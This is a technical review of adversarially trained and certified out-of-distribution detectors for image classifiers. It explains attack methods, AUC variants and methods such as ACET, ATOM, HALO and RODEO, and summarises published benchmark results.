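# Certified and adversarially trained robustness of out-of-distribution detectors

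## What an out-of-distribution detector is and how an attack on it is measured

An out-of-distribution detector is the part of a machine-learning system that flags inputs unlike the training data. Classifiers need one because they assign every input to one of their classes, even inputs that belong to none of them, and often do so with high confidence. The system can then pass a flagged input to a person or fall back to a safe state.

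An attacker can often get a detector to accept an unfamiliar image by changing its pixels so slightly that a person barely notices, even if the detector performs well on ordinary inputs. Researchers have developed two defenses. Adversarial training includes such altered images in the training data. Certificates are proofs that no alteration below a stated size can push the model's confidence above a stated value. Both start from unfamiliar inputs that the developers already have, and it is harder to determine how far the protection extends to kinds of input that nobody anticipated.

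*In-distribution data* are the kind of inputs the model was trained to handle, and an *outlier* is an input that does not belong to the model's task. Developers may include some *training outliers* when they train the model. Researchers then measure detection on *test outliers* from collections not used in training. A *novel input* is an outlier from a source that neither set represents. Most of the experiments use small colour images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, CIFAR-100 has a hundred other classes, and SVHN consists of house numbers, so a researcher can train a classifier on one collection and use another as outliers.

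### Scores and thresholds

A classifier $f$ with $K$ classes turns an input $x$ into $K$ real numbers $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$, the logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\exp f_1(x)+\dots+\exp f_K(x)}.$$

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. It ranges from $1/K$, when all logits are equal, up to at most 1. With three classes and logits of 2, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the confidence is about 0.79. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. An input that resembles none of the classes can therefore get a confidence near 1 if one logit is well above the rest.

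A detector assigns each input a numerical score $s(x)$, which should be high for in-distribution inputs and low for outliers. Confidence is the most common score in this literature. The detector accepts an input if its score reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise. With a lower threshold, it accepts more in-distribution inputs but also more outliers.

Researchers mostly report two measures of how well a score separates in-distribution inputs from outliers. The AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random outlier, so 100% is perfect separation and 50% is chance. It does not depend on a threshold. The false positive rate at 95% true positives is the share of outliers that pass when the threshold lets 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. Some papers instead treat outliers as the positive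 class, and their figure under the same name is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

### Outlier exposure

Ordinary training gives a classifier no signal about how to treat anything outside its classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, supplied one by adding a second term to the training loss:

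$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\,\sim\,\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z)\Big].$$

The left-hand term is the usual cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives a high probability to the correct label $y$. The right-hand term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the probabilities for a training outlier $z$. It reaches its minimum, $\log K$, when every class gets probability $1/K$. The image experiments used a weight of $\lambda = 0.5$, chosen so that classification accuracy would hardly fall.

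For CIFAR-10 they fine-tuned an already trained network for ten epochs, drawing outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. Averaged over their test outliers, the AUC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. Under the reversed convention, with the detector catching 95% of outliers, the share of CIFAR-10 images that raised a false alarm fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. On CIFAR-100, which is harder, the AUC rose from 73.1% to 87.9%. The method also works on text, where the AUC for a classifier of newsgroup posts rose from 82.7% to 97.7%.

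The choice of training outliers strongly affects how well a network detects outliers it has not seen. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers. Varied real pictures did help with other outliers, and a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers could then detect emojis and street-sign letters.

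### Searching the neighbourhood of an outlier

Outlier exposure lowers the score at the training outliers and, where it generalises, at other unaltered outliers. Its loss has no term for the points near these outliers, where an attacker searches.

Researchers define "close by" with a norm and a radius $\epsilon$. The ball around an outlier $z$ contains every input within distance $\epsilon$ of it. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\|v\|_\infty=\max_i|v_i|$, distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may shift every value by up to $\epsilon$ at once. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, $\|v\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}$, distance combines the changes to all pixel values, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values slightly. The same $\epsilon$ allows very different changes under the two norms. A CIFAR image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ pixel values, and shifting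 each by 0.01 produces an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.01 but an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.55. Some papers also scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. A radius of 0.01 on the first scale is about 2.5 on the second.

The standard attack is projected gradient ascent on the score. Starting at or near $z$, it repeats the update

$$z_{t+1}=\Pi\big(z_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla s(z_t))\big).$$

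The gradient $\nabla s$ shows, for each pixel value, whether increasing it would raise or lower the score. The update moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the score, and the projection $\Pi$ brings back any value outside the ball or the valid pixel range. The attacker runs tens or hundreds of steps, often from several random starting points, and keeps the input with the highest score.

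Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, illustrate the result with a picture of a chimpanzee, which is an outlier for a CIFAR-10 classifier because chimpanzees are a CIFAR-100 class. An ordinary network was overconfident on the picture, while a network trained with outlier exposure correctly gave it low confidence. Bitterwolf et al. then searched the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.01 around the picture for the point where the second network's confidence was highest. The image they found looks almost the same to a person, but the second network was overconfident on it.

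The attack that worked on the chimpanzee also worked across whole test sets. It cut the outlier-exposure network's AUC from 92.4% to 11.0% with CIFAR-100 images as the outliers, and from 97.6% to 3.7% with SVHN. An AUC of 11% is far worse than chance, because the altered outliers usually scored higher than genuine CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network's AUC fell from 84.3% to 13.0% on the CIFAR-100 outliers, so outlier exposure gave no benefit under attack. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) later repeated the comparison with a different network, different training outliers and a wider mix of attacks. Its outlier-exposure model separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUC of 97.3% before the attack and 0.0% after it.

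A failed attack, however, proves little. Near an outlier, every unit in some layer of the network can be switched off, which makes the gradient exactly zero. Gradient ascent then has no direction to follow, even if a high-scoring point lies elsewhere in the ball. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran 500 steps from five random starts on 1,000 images per test set, and also started attacks from images that had worked against other networks. Without those transferred images, a close relative of outlier exposure looked much more robust than it was. Even with them, Bitterwolf and colleagues thought they might be overestimating the robustness of some methods.

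### Early evidence

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tested two detectors for CIFAR-10 classifiers under attack. One was ODIN, which rescales the logits and makes a small change to the input before it thresholds the confidence. The other was a "confidence-calibrated" classifier, trained to push its probabilities towards uniform on images from a generator network. Both thresholds let 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass. The outliers came from ImageNet, VOC12 (another photo collection), 10,000 internet photographs, the handwritten digits of MNIST and Gaussian noise. The attack took 100 gradient steps towards a randomly chosen class, within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8 or 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

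ODIN had caught more than 78% of the unaltered outliers in every collection. At radius 8 it missed 69% to 82% of the altered images in every collection except Gaussian noise, and at radius 16 it missed 97.4% of the altered ImageNet pictures and 99.8% of the altered digits. Only 4.2% of the altered noise got past the detector at radius 16, but with a different network architecture nearly all of it did. The calibrated classifier did better, missing at most 47.5%. It may be less robust than this suggests, because the attack did not approach complete success even when the authors removed the limit on the size of the change, and they suspected that the network's gradients had stopped being informative.

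Sehwag and colleagues give two reasons to limit the size of the change, even though an outlier has no correct label to preserve. First, an attacker often wants to keep the content of the starting picture, for example so that a harmless image stays visibly harmless. Second, a limit lets researchers measure how densely successful attacks are scattered around unaltered outliers. Only the second reason applies to pure noise, and a real attacker starting from noise could ignore the limit.

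The attack also works without access to the network's internals. The same team took 30 images of digits, clothing and noise that Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service had rated "safe". They estimated gradients from the confidence values the service returned, and got it to place all 30 images in each of its four other categories, including "explicit" and "gore", after about 3,000 queries on average.

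Better detectors did not bring safety with them. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked a large vision transformer, pre-trained on a big image collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The two collections look alike and differ only in what the pictures show. The best score on this network had an AUC of 97.98%, against roughly 96% for people. That score is the Mahalanobis distance. It takes the vector $h$ of features from the layer before the logits, fits a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ to each class and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to all of them, and sets

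$$s(x)=-\min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k),$$

so that an input far from every class gets a low score. A relative version subtracts from each class distance the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the in-distribution features together. Fort also tested CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, by comparing each picture with the class names of both collections. The attack changed 128 CIFAR-10 images by at most 1/255 per pixel value.

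| Score | AUC before attack | AUC after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.68% | below 10% |

These numbers come from a radius of 1/255, about two-fifths of the one in the chimpanzee experiment, and they depend heavily on where the attacker can intervene. The transformer takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so the pipeline first enlarges the small CIFAR pictures. Fort altered the enlarged version, which gives the attacker 144 times as many values to change. When the attack could change only the original 32 by 32 picture, the Mahalanobis AUC fell no further than 93.11%, on a smaller sample of 32 images. An attacker who can submit only a CIFAR-sized file would therefore achieve far less at this radius.

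Averaging the scores of two networks helped somewhat. For the relative distance, it raised the AUC after the attack from about 69% for either network alone to 78.64%. These comparisons use a fixed attack of 30 steps, so a stronger attack could lower the AUCs and perhaps change how the scores rank. Outliers that look nothing like the training data were no safer. With house numbers instead of CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the Mahalanobis AUC dropped from 99.40% to 34.47%. Researchers have continued to test undefended scores under attack into 2026.

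### Disguised outliers, false alarms and changed labels

Fort also ran the attack in the opposite direction, altering a CIFAR-100 picture of a crab until the detector classified it as an outlier. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes both this attack and the disguised chimpanzee from the more familiar adversarial example. A disguised outlier is an input from outside the task whose score the attacker has raised, so the system acts on a meaningless class. A forced false alarm is an in-distribution input whose score the attacker has lowered, so the system refuses something it could have handled. The more familiar adversarial example is an in-distribution input with a changed label, where the attacker targets the classifier, not the detector, to make it assign the wrong class.

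Training a classifier to keep its label when an in-distribution image is perturbed gives little protection against perturbed outliers. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had been adversarially trained on in-distribution images at radius 8, and measured how often they could force an image into a randomly chosen class. The attack succeeded on 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 54.9% of VOC12 photographs and 87.9% of Gaussian noise images, but only 5.1% of MNIST digits. Training for provable robustness has the same gap, because its proofs cover balls around in-distribution inputs. For one network trained this way on MNIST, attacks at the radius used in training succeeded on 0.6% of digits and 72.1% of ImageNet pictures.

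*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) addresses both false alarms and disguised outliers by training on altered examples of both kinds. Most of the certified work covers only disguised outliers. Meinke and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. The first is that the correct answer is clearer for disguised outliers. A chimpanzee with invisible changes is still a chimpanzee, so a CIFAR-10 classifier should not accept it. The correct answer is less clear for an altered picture of a dog. If the change resembles ordinary camera noise, the picture is still in-distribution. If the change is a pattern that no camera would produce, flagging the picture is arguably right, and a proof that the detector never flags it would guarantee the wrong behavior.

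Their other reason is that robustness around in-distribution inputs tends to lower accuracy on unaltered ones, which few developers will accept. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 classifier with certified labels at a radius of 2/255 that had an accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 90.1% for their own ordinarily trained network.

These are fair reasons, but the survey's formal definition of a robust detector requires correct decisions on altered inputs of both kinds, and an attacker who wants to overwhelm human reviewers would choose to cause false alarms. The argument about the correct answer is the weaker of the two, because it loses much of its force when the change is too small to see, since a dog with invisible changes is still a dog.

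### Three versions of the AUC under attack

With the in-distribution side held fixed, the question becomes how well unaltered in-distribution inputs separate from outliers that an attacker has altered as effectively as possible. Write $x$ for a random in-distribution input, $z$ for a random outlier and $B(z,\epsilon)$ for the ball around it. The ordinary AUC and the worst-case AUC are

$$\text{AUC}=P\big[s(x)>s(z)\big],\qquad \text{worst-case AUC}=P\Big[s(x)>\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}s(z')\Big].$$

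Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for networks of realistic size, but it can be bounded from below and above. An attack finds some point in the ball, and the score there, $s_{\text{att}}(z)$, is a lower bound on the maximum. A certificate gives a provable upper bound, $s_{\text{cert}}(z)$. One way to obtain it is interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper limits for every unit, layer by layer. For the chimpanzee, Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that the confidence of one of their certified networks stays below 22.7% in the whole ball, where 10% would be complete uncertainty.

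Substituting $s_{\text{att}}$ for the maximum gives the adversarial AUC, and substituting $s_{\text{cert}}$ gives the guaranteed AUC. Take any single pair $(x,z)$. If $s(x)$ beats the certified bound, it also beats the true maximum, and if it beats the true maximum, it beats whatever the attack found. The pairs that count towards the guaranteed AUC are thus a subset of those that count towards the worst-case AUC, which are in turn a subset of those that count towards the adversarial AUC. Averaging over all pairs preserves the order:

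$$\text{guaranteed AUC}\;\le\;\text{worst-case AUC}\;\le\;\text{adversarial AUC}.$$

Suppose four in-distribution inputs score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and there are four outliers, which makes sixteen pairs. The right-hand columns show how many outliers score below each in-distribution input.

| Outlier scores | Values | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 15/16 ≈ 94% |
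| Attacked | 0.4, 0.7, 0.85, 0.92 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10/16 ≈ 63% |
| Certified | 0.5, 0.82, 0.93, 0.97 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7/16 ≈ 44% |

The worst-case AUC lies somewhere between 7/16 and 10/16. This gap reflects what the researchers don't know about the detector, so a better attack could lower the upper bound, or a tighter proof could raise the lower one, without any change to the detector itself.

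The detector looks worse when measured at a single threshold. A threshold of 0.60 accepts all four in-distribution inputs, but it also accepts one of the four outliers when they are clean and three when they are attacked. The certified bounds imply that no attack can get more than three accepted, so the worst case at this threshold is exactly three in four, even though the worst-case AUC remains uncertain.

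Published guaranteed AUCs are 0 for every method without a certificate, because the only available upper bound on the confidence for an out-of-distribution input is 1, and no in-distribution input can score above that. A 0 means only that no guarantee has been proved, and is not evidence that an attack would succeed. However, the usual software counts a tie as half a win, so a network that gives every input the same confidence gets an AUC of 50%. If rounding pushes many in-distribution confidences to exactly 1, they tie with the trivial bound, and even a detector without a certificate appears to have a positive guarantee. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore propose a conservative AUC that gives no credit for ties, and they report that it does not change any of their published numbers.

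The worst-case AUC takes the maximum score within the ball around each outlier and then averages over the outliers. A stricter version would also take the worst case over the outliers, comparing every in-distribution input with the single highest-scoring outlier. Meinke and colleagues reject this version as uninformative, because one bad outlier is enough to bring it close to zero. In the example, every in-distribution input would be compared with the outlier that reaches 0.92 under attack, and only the input with a score of 0.95 would beat it, for an AUC of 1/4. Adding one outlier with a score of 0.99 would reduce the AUC to 0, however many other outliers there were. Large image collections nearly always contain a few such pictures, some of them mislabelled examples of the in-distribution classes, so almost every detector would get the same result. Because the worst-case AUC averages over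 the outliers, it can be high even when the detector fails completely on some of them. A value of 90% is compatible with one outlier in ten having a point in its ball that outscores every in-distribution input.

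## Adversarial training on outliers

The worst-case AUC depends on the highest score anywhere in the ball around an outlier, but outlier exposure lowers the score only at the ball's centre. In adversarial outlier exposure, an attack searches the ball around each training outlier for the point that the network currently handles worst, and the network trains on the point it finds instead of the original image.

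### The min-max objective

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proposed a method of this kind, called ACET, in the same paper in which they proved that common networks become overconfident far from their training data. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, write its loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\,\sim\,\text{out}}\Big[\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}u(z')\Big],\qquad u(z')=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z').$$

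Without the maximum, this is the ordinary outlier exposure loss. The inner step runs projected gradient ascent on $u$ inside the ball with the weights fixed. The outer step then updates the weights to lower $u$ at the resulting image. Each update can move the worst point, so the search starts again for every batch. The HALO experiments use ten search steps of size 2/255 within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Every search step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, and Meinke and colleagues found that this kind of training takes too much compute to be feasible at ImageNet resolution.

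If the true maximum of $u$ were $\log K$, its lowest possible value, the network would give uniform probabilities throughout the ball. But the search may not find the maximum, so the observed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss.

There is also a small mismatch between $u$ and the confidence. With three classes, the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give $u\approx1.61$. The probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001 give a lower confidence but a higher $u$, about 2.77, because one class has almost no probability. An attack that maximizes $u$ can therefore end at a point that does not have the highest confidence in the ball.

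### Which inputs each method perturbs

ACET perturbs only the outliers, so it does not protect against forced false alarms. ALOE, by Chen and colleagues, also perturbs the in-distribution images. It replaces the first term of the loss with a maximum over the ball around each in-distribution image, searching for the point where the correct label gets the lowest probability. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) use the same objective in RATIO, but with $\ell_2$ balls.

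ATOM, a second method from Chen and colleagues (2021), returns to perturbing only outliers but chooses them differently. Most images in a large outlier collection look nothing like the in-distribution data, so the network soon rejects them easily and they add almost nothing to training. ATOM therefore selects the outliers that the current network scores as most similar to in-distribution data, trains on those, and perturbs a subset of them. Its classifier has $K+1$ classes, with the extra one for outliers, and the detector rejects an input when the probability of that class exceeds a threshold.

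*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method Is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri and colleagues, 2022) separates the detector from the classifier. Its method, ATD, turns each image into a feature vector using a classifier that already resists attacks on its labels. A discriminator then learns to tell the features of in-distribution images from those of outliers, using perturbed images of both kinds. A generator trained alongside it produces artificial feature vectors, giving the discriminator more varied outliers than the collection of outlier images contains. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) reports that both ALOE and ATD take their training outliers from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs.

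| Method | Perturbs in-distribution images | Perturbs outliers | Source of training outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | no | yes | an image collection |
| ALOE | yes | yes | Tiny ImageNet |
| RATIO | yes ($\ell_2$) | yes ($\ell_2$) | an image collection |
| ATOM | no | some of them | the hardest images in a collection |
| ATD | yes | yes | Tiny ImageNet and generated features |

The choice of side also determines which test is fair. An attacker who may alter both kinds of input can move an in-distribution image and an outlier by $\epsilon$ each towards the other, which in effect doubles the attacker's budget. A two-sided AUC is therefore not comparable with the adversarial AUC, where the attacker alters only the outliers.

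### A robust classifier can be a poor detector

Lyons Keenan and colleagues constructed a two-dimensional example to test whether robustness on one side carries over to the other. Two squares with sides of length 3 contain the two classes, and two more squares, to the upper left and lower right, contain outliers. The attacker may shift each coordinate by up to 1.5, so points from each square can reach anywhere in a larger square with sides of length 6. These larger squares do not overlap, so a perfectly robust classifier and detector exist. The team trained a small network in four ways and accepted a point if its confidence reached 0.9.

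Ordinary outlier exposure separated the unaltered points perfectly but failed against both kinds of attack. When training also perturbed the in-distribution points, the network gave the correct class everywhere in the two larger class squares but still accepted points in the larger outlier squares. Perturbing only the outliers had the opposite effect. Only the network trained on both kinds of perturbed points resisted both attacks.

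Lyons Keenan and colleagues based their method, HALO, on this result. It builds on TRADES, an existing way to train robust classifiers, which treats being right on the original image and not changing one's answer nearby as separate goals. For an in-distribution image $x$ and an outlier $z$, the losses are

$$\ell_{\text{in}}=-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),p(x')\big)+\gamma\,h(x),$$

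$$\ell_{\text{out}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z),\text{uniform}\big)+\beta\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z),p(z')\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The two parts of $\ell_{\text{out}}$ make the output uniform at the outlier and keep it from changing within the ball. The helper term $h(x)$ counters the tendency of adversarial training to push the boundary between classes further from the data than the chosen radius requires. It doubles the perturbation that the search found and trains the network to give the resulting image the label that an ordinary classifier assigns to the image with the original perturbation. The network's prediction should then stay the same within the radius but be able to change beyond it.

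They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a common image network, and attacked with 40 gradient steps at radius 8/255. With CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, the AUCs (in percent) were as follows:

| Training | No attack | Attack on in-distribution images | Attack on outliers | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 90.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 91.4 | 3.3 | 49.8 | 0.1 |
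| TRADES | 71.7 | 57.3 | 58.6 | 44.5 |
| ALOE | 73.8 | 50.8 | 53.7 | 31.9 |
| ATD | 80.1 | 53.6 | 60.5 | 35.0 |
| HALO | 83.4 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 48.9 |

As its design suggests, ATOM offers almost no protection when the attacker alters CIFAR-10 images. TRADES reaches an AUC of 58.6% when the attacker alters outliers, higher than ALOE's, even though it never sees an outlier during training and the example in the plane suggests that it should fail. On real images, then, some robustness carries over from in-distribution images to outliers. The tradeoff is weak detection when nobody attacks, and adding outliers to training helps considerably. In a separate comparison at similar robust accuracy, averaged over six sets of test outliers, the clean AUC rose from 71.9% for TRADES to 90.2% for HALO without the helper term, and the AUC under attack on the outliers rose from 60.8% to 77.9%. The helper term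 added about two points to each.

A similar helper term for the outliers made detection worse, lowering the average AUC under attack on both sides from 60.4% to 51.1%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that the extra margin is useful for outliers. Test images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes closely resemble the training images, but test outliers may differ a great deal from training outliers. A network that stays uncertain well beyond the ball around each training outlier is more likely to be uncertain about test outliers too.

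HALO's 48.9% in the last column is slightly worse than chance. Other test outliers are easier, and under the same attack HALO scores 61.9% on SVHN and 70.6% on textures. When CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution data, none of the methods reaches 50% with both sides under attack, and HALO scores 43.0% against CIFAR-10 even when the attacker alters only the outliers. The number of classes explains little of this, because HALO scores only 50.6% in that last test when trained on 25 of the 100 classes. When German traffic signs are the in-distribution data and textures are the outliers, its AUC falls only from 99.8% to 94.3% under the two-sided attack. Robust detection at this radius seems achievable when the in-distribution images are uniform and the outliers look very different.

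The two-sided methods are also much less accurate as classifiers. HALO classifies 84.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The ResNet-18 networks that Meinke and colleagues trained with ACET and ATOM reached 93.4% and 93.6%, compared with 95.0% for ordinary training. Meinke and colleagues used a smaller radius, so the comparison is rough, but it fits their argument for not perturbing in-distribution images.

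### Training outliers close to the data

RODEO keeps the adversarial training simple and focuses on the outliers used for it. Mirzaei and colleagues first replaced the Tiny ImageNet outliers in ALOE and ATD with house numbers, handwritten digits or Gaussian noise. CIFAR-10 networks then became much worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images, especially under attack.

They explain this with a small model. In-distribution inputs follow a Gaussian with unit variance centred at 0, the test outliers follow one centred at $a$, and the training outliers follow one centred at $a'$, which is at least as far from 0 as $a$. The best robust classifier for the training data cuts the space halfway between 0 and $a'$. If an attacker can move any input by $\epsilon$ under the $\ell_2$ norm, the two error rates are

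$$1-\Phi\Big(\frac{\|a'\|}{2}-\epsilon\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad 1-\Phi\Big(\frac{a^{\top}a'}{\|a'\|}-\frac{\|a'\|}{2}-\epsilon\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The left-hand rate is for in-distribution inputs and the right-hand rate is for test outliers. Suppose that $a$ and $a'$ lie in the same direction, that $\|a\|=4$ and that $\epsilon=0.5$. With training outliers at distance 4 as well, the attacker succeeds on 6.7% of inputs on either side. At distance 6 the boundary moves out to 3, and the attacker gets 31% of the test outliers accepted. At distance 8 the boundary runs through the middle of the test outliers, and the figure is 69%. The attacker hardly ever succeeds on in-distribution inputs by then, but the total error still rises.

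A companion result supports using varied training outliers. If they all lie in one direction from the in-distribution data, the detector accepts every test outlier on the opposite side as in-distribution. If they cover a whole sphere around the data, the best boundary is a sphere of half the radius, which catches test outliers in every direction. The proof assumes very little spread around each centre, no attacker, and test outliers at the same distance as the training outliers. It does not show how much variety a real task needs.

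RODEO generates outliers that are close and varied, starting from the names of the in-distribution classes. A word-embedding model finds related words, such as "nail" for "screw", and a filter drops those that mean nearly the same thing. Fixed phrases add damaged versions, such as "a photo of a broken screw". The method then adds noise to a real in-distribution image, and a diffusion model removes the noise while CLIP steers the result towards one of the new descriptions. The amount of noise is random, so some images change slightly and others a lot. A check then discards images that still match the original class. The classifier has an extra class for outliers, as in ATOM, and trains on perturbed versions of both the real and the generated images.

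Mirzaei and colleagues attacked both in-distribution and outlier images with 1,000 gradient steps from ten random starts, at radius 8/255 for small images. In their one-class task on CIFAR-10, one class is the in-distribution data and the other nine are the outliers. With the generated outliers and ordinary training, the attack reduced the AUC from 93.1% to 0.0%. With adversarial training, the AUC fell from 87.4% to 70.2%. On the harder test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it fell from 83.0% to 0.0% with ordinary training and from 75.6% to 37.8% with adversarial training. Well-chosen outliers thus provided no robustness by themselves. Adversarial training greatly raised the AUC under attack in both tasks, but left it well below chance for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. ATD had almost the same AUC on that test, 37.1%, but on LSUN's pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes RODEO had 85.1% and ATD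 68.1%.

The gain from generating outliers depends strongly on the task. In the one-class setting, Mirzaei and colleagues kept the adversarial training the same and changed only the outliers. The table gives the AUC, in percent, before and after the attack. The medical and industrial images are larger, and the attack on them used a radius of 2/255.

| In-distribution data | Gaussian noise as outliers | ImageNet as outliers | Generated outliers |
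|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.4 / 15.2 | 87.3 / 69.3 | 87.4 / 70.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 60.1 / 11.6 | 90.0 / 42.8 | 99.4 / 94.6 |
| Head CT scans | 59.0 / 0.5 | 61.8 / 1.3 | 87.3 / 68.6 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 40.7 / 0.0 | 62.7 / 23.4 | 79.6 / 58.3 |
| Industrial parts | 41.9 / 0.0 | 64.6 / 0.0 | 61.5 / 14.9 |

For CIFAR-10, a fixed collection of ordinary photographs works almost as well as the generated images. For digits and head scans, photographs are far from the data, and the generated images help far more. Part of that advantage comes from the fixed phrases, which describe cracks, holes, fractures and contamination, and so anticipate the kinds of faults in the medical and industrial tests. The generator also draws on the 67 million images it was trained on. The results are good evidence that outliers close to the data help, but weaker evidence about defects that none of the phrases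 would suggest.

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) propose a method called AROS in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. An embedding is the vector a network uses to represent an input internally, and a system is stable in Lyapunov's sense if a small disturbance stays small. AROS aims to make these embeddings robust, whereas RODEO changes the training images.

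### Why success is hard to verify

A good test result is hard to interpret because the search during training and the attack during testing are usually variants of the same algorithm. A change to the weights can reduce the training loss either by lowering the highest score in the ball or by leaving a high score in place and flattening the area around it, so that the search no longer reaches it.

In a simple example, an attacker can shift one pixel value by $u$, between −0.01 and 0.01. The score is 0.1 up to $u=0.008$, then rises linearly to 0.9 at $u=0.01$. The gradient is zero at the original picture, so gradient ascent from there never moves. A random start lands on the slope one time in ten, and at least one of five random starts does so about 41% of the time. If the score rises only when ten of a CIFAR image's 3,072 pixel values all increase by more than 0.008 together, a single random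 start has a one in ten billion chance of landing where the score rises. Adding steps or a few restarts would not help, but an attacker who knew which pixel values to increase could still fool the detector.

Detectors are more prone to this problem than ordinary classifiers. A robust classifier still has to distinguish its classes near in-distribution images, whereas adversarial outlier exposure explicitly trains the output to be flat around outliers. Meinke and colleagues therefore combined several attacks. One was a 500-step gradient attack with five restarts that adjusts its own step size. Another ran for 200 steps with momentum, halving the step size whenever the score failed to rise. This second attack started from seven points in each ball: the point closest to plain grey, three random points, and three copies of the original image with slight noise added to move them off an exactly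 flat spot. They also used Square Attack, which makes 5,000 trial changes without using gradients. Every attack tried to increase the detector's actual score rather than a substitute such as $u$.

Under these attacks, the published ACET and ATOM networks were much less robust than the ATOM paper had claimed. Meinke and colleagues then retrained both methods using the original code but a ResNet-18, a radius of 0.01 and training outliers from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the adversarial AUC was 4.0% for ACET and 21.7% for ATOM, compared with 0.7% for ordinary outlier exposure. With SVHN as the outliers, ACET's AUC fell from 99.3% to 4.6% under attack. Smooth noise was the exception, with adversarial AUCs of 40.2% for ACET and 73.2% for ATOM.

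Bitterwolf and colleagues had reported a much higher adversarial AUC for ACET on the same pair of collections and at the same radius. Their network was different, and less accurate even with ordinary training. They drew their training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the source of CIFAR-10. Meinke and colleagues note that every method had trouble separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 when OpenImages was used instead. The attacks also differed, since Bitterwolf and colleagues used gradient steps and images transferred from other networks. Because all three changed at once, we cannot tell from the two figures which change matters most. Chance may also play a part, as Meinke and colleagues found that training ACET or ATOM gives inconsistent results and sometimes produces almost no robustness. But retraining alone does not explain the low figures, since the ATOM team's published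 networks did even worse.

The figures for ATOM vary just as much between papers. The table gives the AUC under attack in percent, with the in-distribution dataset named first.

| Evaluation | Inputs under attack | Radius | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meinke and colleagues | outliers | 0.01 | 21.7 | 50.3 |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | outliers | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 49.8 | 0.0 |
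| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | both | 8/255 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | both | 8/255 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

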